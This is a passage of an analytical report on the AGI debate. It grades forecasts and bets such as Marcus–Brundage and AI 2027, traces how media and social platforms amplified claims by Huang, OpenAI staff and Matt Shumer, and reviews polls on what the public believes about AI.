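2,000 × *q* = 20,000 × (1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17 percent chance of winning. The money isn't a strong test of his conviction, since both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result only decides who picks the charity.

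Even with all seven of the others, Brundage needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks to reach eight. Winning would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agreed in advance, but losing would be much weaker evidence against it. A system could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do and still fall short because it can't write a great film.

In September 2026, Marcus at first knew of no AI that had succeeded on any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and then credited Astra with one or two. Even if the count is two, Brundage needs six more with little over a year to go. But Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count doesn't settle it. Current models may well pass some of the tasks, such as answering questions about a new novel, if someone sets up a proper trial.

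### Dates that have passed

In 2024 Musk said that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. No such system existed by the end of 2025. GPT-5, for example, lacked the long-term memory that nearly every human has. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made Musk a similar offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, after he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, a date that has not yet passed.

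The forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to judge because Marcus described it more broadly than Amodei did. In his "dud" essay of August 2023, Marcus reported that Amodei had recently projected AGI in two to three years. By the end of August 2026 there was no general agreement that AGI had arrived, so the forecast failed as Marcus worded it. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also in August 2023, Amodei had described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. Many people would say that the models of 2026 meet that description.

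The Nautilus essay mocks two older forecasts, which have fared differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2021 that computers that could think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years away. People now use chatbots for legal documents and medical advice, though whether chatbots think is disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that it was obvious the technology would outdo radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The essay pointed out that by 2022 deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's advice would have been bad even if the software had read scans better than radiologists, because reading scans is only part of their job.

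### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. The group included many smaller predictions so that people could check them along the way.

In February 2026 it published grades for its 2025 predictions, measuring the pace of actual progress against the pace in the scenario. At a pace of 50 percent, a change that the scenario expected to take one year would take two. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

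The scenario's forecasts of benchmark scores were among its least accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best score was forecast to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. Revenue slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the best SWE-bench score for the end of 2025, and they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies took in. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes that survey in more detail.

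The 65 percent depends on how the group averages its results. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead and, to its credit, accepted the lower figure. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research also did badly, though that number is uncertain. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors called it "more of an educated guess", since nobody can observe the speedup directly.

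By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the group had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one about SWE-bench, and this would tend to raise the result. It also dropped some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The group acknowledged a clear miss in the scenario, which had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

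It also announced that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them more useful for some purposes but harder to score, because a missed date no longer counts against the forecast if governments or companies slow development.

The predictions that made the scenario famous are for dates that haven't arrived yet. In February 2026, two of its authors expected fully automated coding later than the title year. Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

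Kokotajlo had earned some credit with a similar exercise from 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date on the 2021 piece could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". Two years later, the forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026) graded the essay's eight main predictions. It rated three as on track, left four undecided, and rated the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

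### What the experts expect

Skeptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 475 people answered, of whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked at companies.

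The survey question gave no date, so a researcher who expects a new method to deliver AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely", as could one who expects it in 2100. It also didn't define a current approach. If a system built in 2028 has a memory that today's models lack, both sides could claim the survey supports them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about dates, using a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about. The experts also disagreed a great deal, which the median forecast doesn't show.

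The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from June 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The report's demanding definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so someone could accept both the 2050 forecast and Brockman's claim to be nearly there by his own definition.

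The question also asks what a panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute has had this difficulty before, when it had to correct its account of an earlier question that asked people to predict the panel's verdict, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also forecast METR's longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate for the end of 2026, which can be checked much sooner than a forecast for 2050. At the time of the survey in the spring, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. In eight months, the horizon will reach about 3.3 hours at METR's long-run doubling rate, or about 10 hours at the faster rate since 2024, so the experts were in effect predicting a return to the slower trend.

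The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust the experts' dates for benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to revise the 2050 figure, because many of them may think benchmarks are a poor guide to whole jobs. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, overestimating SWE-bench scores in 2025.

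The record on Metaculus is mixed. In July 2023 its forecasters expected general AI in 2033, The Decoder reported. Three years later, its list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The date had barely changed, so the expected wait had shrunk from about ten years to six. In spring 2023 the median forecast for an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI, was around 2026, but by July 2026 it had slipped to August 2028. These medians can also shift when new people join, even if no one changes their mind.

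### What a fair score would need

Counting hits and misses favors skeptics. Someone who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be wrong only in the year it does, when a warning would have mattered most. Proponents have a different advantage, since they can move the date when a forecast fails. A fair comparison requires both sides to give probabilities for the same events and to agree in advance on a definition, a deadline and a judge.

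The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score. For a single forecast, it is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Metaculus users who gave 90 percent to a win on the image bet in 2023 scored 0.81. One forecast can go wrong through bad luck, so the score is informative only when averaged over many questions that don't all depend on the same thing.

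Most of the famous claims can't be graded this way. Marcus wrote that generative AI "might" be a dud, and Musk said "probably", but neither word specifies a probability. Even the ten-task bet gives a usable probability for only one side. By accepting those odds, Brundage implied that he had at least a 91 percent chance of winning, which would give him a score of about 0.83 or worse if he loses. The terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and someone in his position should take the bet if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in eleven.

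## How do news media and social platforms amplify or deflate AGI claims?

Most people hear about AGI from headlines or posts on X (formerly Twitter), and few read the terms of a bet or the notes to a benchmark. Claims about AGI and criticisms of them often lose their conditions as people repeat them.

### From announcement to correction

A typical claim starts with a company launching a new model. An executive describes the model in a briefing, an interview or a post, and the company publishes its best test scores. A forum post, *Against credulous AI hype*, says people should treat such material as advertising for customers and investors. That is good advice about what a company chooses to emphasize, though the test scores can still be true.

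When a company launches a language model, reporters need a story the same day, so an executive's most striking sentence tends to become the headline. People who tried the model before its release publish reviews, which bring them readers and bring the company praise from people it doesn't employ. Once the public has the model, users post screenshots of its mistakes, and a funny one can bring an unknown person a large audience. Experts correct the executive's claim and sometimes the screenshots too, which brings them readers and invitations to comment on the next launch.

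The launch of GPT-6 Astra is a small example of how qualifications get lost as results spread. In its first post on X, ARC Prize reported both of the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores and said the higher one came from a new harness, but many news reports still got the comparison with other models wrong. Most of the audience would have missed that qualification if it had been in a later post. When Marcus reproduced the posts, the first had 293,000 views, while a later one in the same series, about how Astra took notes during the games, had 19,000.

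### Who gets to try a model first

Early access matters because hardly anyone else has used the model for long on launch day. After the Astra launch, Marcus complained that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". He called this a sound marketing strategy that often misleads people, because the initial enthusiasm fades.

He didn't say who had been invited, and the pattern has exceptions. ARC Prize must have had access to Astra before the launch, since it published its results that day, but it declined to call the model AGI. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison had used GPT-5 for two weeks by then, and he liked it a great deal but wrote that it was not a dramatic departure from earlier models.

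Early reviews can be too favorable on average, even if every reviewer is honest. Companies have little reason to invite people who disliked their last model, and reviewers who want to be invited again have some incentive to be kind. Testers also tend to be programmers, so their reviews are most informative about programming, which models do best.

Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a startup that makes AI writing tools, published *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (Shumer, 2026) on February 5, the day OpenAI released the model, under the heading "Full Autonomy Has Arrived". He had early access to OpenAI's Codex app and evidently to the model, since he described several runs of more than eight hours and how his habits had changed.

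Shumer's review is more useful than its heading, because it lists faults, such as slow runs and summaries full of jargon, and discloses that he had invested in a company whose software he used in one test. But he didn't say how many tasks he had tried or how many had failed. He wrote that the model got things right "almost every time", which could mean 19 times in 20 or 199 in 200, and the difference matters to someone who leaves a program running unattended for eight hours.

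### Huang's answer to Fridman

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* gives the whole exchange in which Huang made his AGI claim of March 2026. Fridman supplied a definition of AGI that he called "ridiculous". It was an AI system that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning that it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

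"I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company worth a billion dollars, Huang said it was possible, because Fridman had said a billion but not "forever". He imagined an agent making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before the business folded. Two billion users would bring in a billion dollars in sales, but Fridman had asked about the company's value. Less than two minutes after saying he thought AGI had been achieved, Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

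Huang agreed that AI could create a billion-dollar app but, in effect, denied that it could do his job. Fridman told him the statement would get a lot of people excited.

Most headlines reported Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had been achieved but left out his qualification. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* was written for investors. The headline of Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* added that Nvidia's chief executive "believes we've finally reached" it, while the article itself quoted his estimate of a zero percent chance. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* also mentioned the zero chance, but it misreported 100,000 agents as 100 and a few billion users as millions. With that few users paying 50 cents each, Huang's example no longer reaches a billion dollars.

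Skeptical coverage relied on the same sentence. TechRadar's *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* put the quotation first and its disagreement second, then explained the viral app and the zero chance in the text. A week after the interview, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) gave a careful account of the exchange and the history of the term. But its photo caption put "AGI has already been achieved" in quotation marks, a sentence that does not appear in the transcript of that exchange.

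The worst version came from gentic.news, a site that publishes AI-generated news. Its article *Jensen Huang Claims NVIDIA Has 'Achieved AGI' in Lex Fridman Interview* (2026) was based on a post on X that quoted one sentence. The article took "we" to mean Nvidia, which turned a remark about the state of AI into a claim that Nvidia had built AGI. The page showed 202 views, so it probably misled very few people.

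Kahn writes that Huang was "no doubt" aware of the headlines he would generate, which may be true but is a guess about motive. Someone who only wanted to sell chips could have left out the qualification about Nvidia. The claim also didn't lift the company's shares, which fell 0.3 percent, according to Fortune (2026). When Huang declared AGI again in September, he added no such qualification, and TechSpot (2026) wrote that both times he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips.

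### The promotion of GPT-5

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went wrong in a different way, because the public heard the promotion before they could use the model. In July, Sam Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that the model had answered a question he couldn't, and that he felt useless beside it. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. On August 7 he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

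Sam Altman told reporters that GPT-5 lacked something important for AGI, since it didn't keep learning once people were using it. That warning got much less attention than his comparison of the model to a PhD-level expert.

People were disappointed with GPT-5 for several reasons. Some had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Others were angry that OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, whose manner they liked. The automatic switch that sent hard questions to the reasoning model was broken for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had also shown a bar chart that gave a score of 52.8 a taller bar than a score of 69.1. The miscounted b's in "blueberry" added to these complaints.

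Only the first of these complaints bears on AGI. A broken switch is evidence about OpenAI's engineering that week, and people who missed GPT-4o were complaining about its replacement's personality as much as its ability. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, but people were already citing "GPT-5 disappoints" as evidence in the argument over scaling.

R&D World quotes Marcus as saying that Altman had campaigned for GPT-5 for three years and that it was "just okay". Marcus had predicted this, and he was right about the reception. His inference about progress is weaker, because GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on a scale he helped devise. OpenAI had released several models between the two, so users saw the improvement in small steps and compared GPT-5 with the model they had just been using.

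### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney reported that they had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on the site and partial progress on 11 others.

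The claim changed when OpenAI staff repeated it. Kevin Weil, a vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, announced that AI had begun to accelerate science and that two researchers had solved ten Erdős problems with its help. In 2023, while at Microsoft, he led *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper on GPT-4 that critics also accused of hype, as Kahn recalls.

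Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun mocked it. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts. Bubeck apologized, saying that he hadn't meant to mislead anyone and that GPT-5 had found only solutions already in the literature.

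"Found solutions to problems listed as open" is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know how Bloom's list works will take it to mean that GPT-5 solved the problems. That misunderstanding could arise without anyone lying. Weil and Bubeck had good reason to want GPT-5 to have solved them, and they didn't ask Bloom before posting.

The correction also obscured how difficult it is to find a forgotten proof. The proof may appear in an old paper under different terms, perhaps in another language, and mathematicians can waste months on a problem that someone has already solved. Bubeck said this in his apology, but OpenAI's embarrassment was more newsworthy.

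In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of the Erdős problems, number 728, more or less autonomously, and that nobody had found the result in earlier work. This was only one problem, compared with the ten claimed in October, and people had given feedback on an initial attempt. Still, anyone who had concluded from October's fiasco that language models could only look up answers to Erdős problems had to revise that view within three months.

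### "Something Big Is Happening"

Five days after his review of GPT-5.3-Codex, Shumer posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X. He had put it on his own site the day before, according to Losey, in *Something Big Is Happening*. In the essay, Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to Covid, and warned that AI would soon do to law, finance and medicine what it had done to programming.

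The post's audience reportedly grew quickly. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views and 53,000 likes. By Thursday morning, two days after the post, the count was 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a New York Magazine article copied on QOSHE. The article warns that X's numbers aren't always reliable. Losey puts the total at more than 80 million within days.

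X counts a view when a post appears in front of a logged-in user, and one person can produce several, so those numbers don't mean that 80 million people read the essay. Mediaite's figures work out at about one like for every 620 views. Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, guaranteed that very few people had read the whole thing, and admitted that he had started and stopped a dozen times himself. He had no data on readers, but he was surely right that views greatly exaggerate readership.

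In the shortened Fortune version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) declared that the debate about whether AI was "hitting a wall" was over. He wrote that anyone who still thought so hadn't used the current models, had an incentive to play them down, or was remembering 2024. This leaves out skeptics who use the latest models every day and find them unreliable. He also blamed free versions of the tools, which he said were over a year behind the paid ones. That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had given free users limited access to GPT-5 six months earlier.

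His own review is the best check on the essay's description of his work. In the essay, he says he describes what he wants in plain English, leaves for four hours and comes back to finished software that needs no corrections. In the review, he says he wrote "extremely detailed prompts", set out tests in advance and still preferred other models for visual design. Both accounts could be honest, since a programmer may think of a detailed specification as plain English. But the essay, written for a general audience, left out the details from his review for programmers that would help a lawyer judge whether the same thing could happen to her work.

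Shumer had reasons to want a large audience. His company sells AI tools, and he asks readers to share the essay and follow him for advice on the best models. Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, mocked it as a salesman's warning that people could escape AI only by paying for it. His colleague Matt Walsh called it "a really good article", so opinions of the essay didn't divide along political lines.

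Marcus quickly replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, calling the post "weaponized hype" and objecting that Shumer gave no data on how often the software worked. He added that Shumer had cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they are based on a 50 percent success rate. He also brought up an AI model that Shumer had promoted in 2024. Independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results, and Shumer apologized, saying he had got ahead of himself, as Malik recounts.

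But Marcus also agreed with Shumer's essay that something had changed recently and that programmers could leave the newest systems to work with less supervision. He wrote this in a list of points he wished he had made to a journalist who asked for comment. The statement he had already given included the phrase "weaponized hype" but not this concession, so other people's articles quoted the phrase without it.

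Fortune published the most detailed rebuttal a day after it ran the essay. In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Kahn (2026) made the familiar point that most professions have nothing like programming's automatic tests. Kahn had himself predicted in a book that AI would transform knowledge work by 2029, but he objected to Shumer's tone and to how quickly Shumer expected the change.

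Kahn draws too strong a conclusion from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Human experts agreed with one another's assessments of the models' work only 71 percent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. Kahn infers that an automatic check might be wrong a third of the time, and that companies can't accept poor work in a third of cases. But graders can disagree about good work, just as two editors can disagree about which of two good articles is better. The automatic grader's agreement rate was also only five percentage points below the experts', which suggests that much of the difficulty of grading comes from the tasks and would arise with human work too.

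Fortune returned to the subject at least twice that month. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, granted that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of the essay irresponsible. At the end of February, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, wrote that viral doomsday essays had seemed to come true that week. Fortune could publish all four pieces without contradicting itself because they had different writers and some were opinion columns. The essay, the rebuttals and the alarm all brought it readers.

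Shumer later defended himself by saying that people deserve a warning "even if there is a 20% chance" (Briefly, *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*). The principle is reasonable, since people buy insurance against far smaller risks. But his essay presented the future as "already here", without telling readers that he was describing a 20% chance.

Shumer also acknowledged using AI to help write the essay. When people dismissed it as AI-generated, Megan McArdle of the Washington Post replied that if such a text could convince so many readers, they should take AI's power more seriously. Her reply supports a claim about AI's ability to persuade, but the essay was about AI replacing lawyers and accountants. Nobody knows how much of the essay's success came from its prose and how much from Shumer's followers and X's recommendation software.

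### What researchers have measured

These four cases are famous because they were extreme, so they can't show how the press usually covers AI. Finding that out requires choosing articles by a rule and counting what is in them.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles from eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. This supports the view that companies largely decide what AI news is about. It doesn't show that the coverage was false or flattering, since a hostile article about a new product would also be counted.

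Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had paid workers label 30 years of New York Times passages about AI. The passages were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though fears about losing control of AI had become more common. The study predates ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since.

Exaggeration often starts before a reporter is involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers and the resulting news. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it didn't. The study covered only health news and can't prove that the releases caused the difference, but Weil's post acted much like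 an exaggerated press release in the Erdős affair.

An accurate article may not undo a misleading headline. *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (Ecker et al., 2014) reports experiments in which slanted headlines affected what people remembered or inferred even after they had read the text. So Tom's Guide did some good by quoting Huang's zero percent figure in the article, but probably less than if it had put the figure in the headline.

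Research on social platforms has mostly measured sentiment. In *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months*, Leiter and colleagues (2023) used software to classify the emotions in more than 300,000 tweets. The tweets were mostly positive, and joy was the most common emotion, but joy declined over the period and negative surprise increased. Tweets in English were more favorable than those in other languages.

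For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 Reddit comments from 388 forums during ChatGPT's first six months. Opinion was more polarized in technology forums than elsewhere. If that is still true, people who follow the AGI debate there will overestimate how divided everyone else is.

Software that scores emotion is bad at detecting sarcasm and could count "great, it told me to walk to the car wash" as praise. A tweet about enjoying ChatGPT also doesn't show what its writer thinks about AGI. Since 2023, X and Reddit have charged for much of the data that researchers used to collect for free, which makes large studies harder to repeat. No published study appears to have followed a set of AGI claims from first post to correction and compared the audiences. The common assertions that hype reaches more people than corrections do, or that skeptics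 dominate the conversation, therefore rely on hand-picked examples.

### Do skeptics profit from attention?

Malik thinks everyone in the Shumer affair was selling something, whether a book, a newsletter or a reputation. That is true of Marcus, who has written books critical of AI and publishes a newsletter that readers can pay to support. Skeptics with a public following need a steady supply of failures to discuss, and enthusiasts need breakthroughs. Both also get more attention by using a phrase like "weaponized hype" than by listing the points on which their opponent is right.

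Huang runs a company worth trillions of dollars that sells the chips these models run on. A skeptic with a newsletter has far less money at stake, no launch budget, and usually no early access. But money is an imperfect guide to bias, since someone who has spent 30 years on a theory may defend it as stubbornly as any shareholder. Marcus called Astra impressive on the day it launched, which is some evidence in his favor, though weaker because he also took the model's success as a vindication of his own ideas.

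Another complaint is that critics repeat a company's boasts in order to condemn them, a practice the historian Lee Vinsel named "criti-hype" in 2021. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with Meta's claims about its power to make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is supporting the company's pitch to advertisers. The charge fits people who accept a company's claims about its technology and fear the result, but not technical skeptics such as Marcus, who argues that the technology does less than its makers say.

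The press also likes a debate with two sides. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and argued that the second camp was basically right. Marcus and others objected at length. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, a position that neither label describes. This view makes a duller headline than either extreme, but plenty of people hold some version of it, including programmers who use language models all day and don't expect AGI from them.

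### Do failures travel further than their fixes?

Language models' mistakes probably spread more widely online than news that they have been fixed, though nobody appears to have measured this. When a model recommends walking to a car wash to get a car washed, the answer is funny and anyone can understand the mistake in seconds. When a later model correctly answers "drive", few people have a reason to post it. The date of a fix is also often unknown, because companies update their models without announcing which silly questions they now get right.

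In the best-known study of how rumors spread, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, and the results suggested that this was because they were more novel. The study applies only partly to screenshots of language models failing, because a screenshot of a real failure isn't false, at least when it is new. It becomes misleading later, when someone presents it as evidence about current models. The finding about novelty probably still applies, since a model that fails a child's question is more surprising than one that answers it correctly.

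News that a model's failure has been fixed spreads when someone gains from spreading it, and so do corrections. OpenAI advertised the correct count of r's in "strawberry" when it had a reasoning model to promote. Bloom's reply about the Erdős problems spread widely with help from prominent people at rival laboratories, who had good reason to welcome it. Only the company that made a model has a similar interest in announcing that an old screenshot is out of date, and it usually prefers to talk about harder tasks than counting letters.

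## What does the general public believe?

Polls about trust in AI, or about AI and jobs, mostly measure distrust of AI and its makers, or dislike of its effects, rather than doubt about what it can do. Commentators often say that the public doesn't believe the hype about AI, and they tend to cite these polls as evidence.

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by telephone on March 19–23 and asked them to suppose it was proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3 percent would then rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both and 14 percent wanted only the human. Using both makes sense if the two make different mistakes. But the 14 percent chose the less accurate reader, so unless they rejected the premise, their objection wasn't about the AI's ability.

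### What people think AI can do now

In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, 43 percent of Americans rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than humans', 21 percent as about the same and 17 percent as better. Adults under 45 leaned the other way, with 48 percent rating AI as equal or better and 38 percent as worse.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports how Americans compare AI with people on particular tasks. Americans still think AI does worse on every task that Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. But the share who say so has fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that share moved to "about as well" rather than "better".

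Gallup's title refers to a different result, the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good. That share was 40 percent in 2023, fell to 31 percent by 2025 and rose to 39 percent in 2026. It ended up nearly the same even though people came to doubt AI's abilities somewhat less over those three years.

It isn't always clear what people have in mind when they answer survey questions about AI. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults on February 17–23 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. About half of the adults didn't use chatbots, so many people who rate AI's reasoning are going by what they have heard.

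*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) describes polls by the research firm Public First in which many Americans thought that AI models were good at math and had perfect memories but were weak at common sense. Dupont and colleagues called this almost the opposite of the truth. It fits the models of 2026 better, since they excel at mathematics and many failed the car wash question, which tests common sense, but the people who gave that answer were probably thinking of ordinary computers.

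### When people expect human-level AI

Public First also asked when an AI "that is as smart as a human" was likely to be developed. In 2024, 55 percent of Americans expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. In the 2024 poll, 28 percent thought it had already happened, nearly two years before Huang first said so.

Many of these people may not have meant AGI in the usual sense. More than 40 percent of Americans in the same research said an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. In its national survey, the subject of *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the Sentience Institute asked specifically about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. The median respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years. Someone could accept that forecast and still doubt that a machine will soon do most people's jobs.

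In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked whether AI development was moving faster than people had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Fifty-one percent said faster, 38 percent about as fast, and 8 percent not as fast. If the public felt let down by exaggerated promises, the 8 percent figure should be higher. But the answers depend on what people had expected, and someone who had expected very little could be surprised by an ordinary chatbot.

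Pollsters more often ask whether AI is advancing too quickly. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 65 percent said it was and 1 percent said it was advancing too slowly. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll in the autumn. These answers express disapproval, but they also suggest that most people think the technology is making real progress.

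The best evidence that the public expects slower progress than specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed members of the public alongside its experts and superforecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

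The three groups' forecasts for the near future hardly differed. The public's median forecast for the longest tasks a model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 was three hours, slightly below the other two groups' medians. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

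The public's two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or roughly ten months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, but the public's median forecasts put the two more than ten years apart. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, though a much milder one. No one person necessarily holds both median views, but the 2037 date seems to reflect a general feeling that such things take a long time more than a prediction about this trend.

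The members of the public in this survey may also be unusual. Forty-two percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 percent of the public in a 2024 Pew survey. The experts in the two surveys gave nearly identical answers, 57.5 and 56 percent. Different answer options could explain part of the gap between the two public samples, but so could the kind of person who agrees to fill in long forecasting questionnaires. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so the 2037 figure can't be used as the public's estimate.

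### Trust in AI and the people who make it

The evidence of distrust is much stronger. In the Economist/YouGov poll of February 13–16, 58 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in AI, while 35 percent trusted it a fair amount or a great deal (YouGov 2026). When Quinnipiac asked in March how often people could trust AI-generated information, 76 percent said only some of the time or hardly ever.

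Quinnipiac's question about trust in AI partly measures doubt about its ability, because a program that invents facts is both unreliable and bad at its job. People who trust AI only some of the time may have noticed this. They can still use it and check what it says, so their distrust is compatible with the finding that 51 percent of Americans use AI to research topics, although one of Quinnipiac's researchers saw a striking contradiction.

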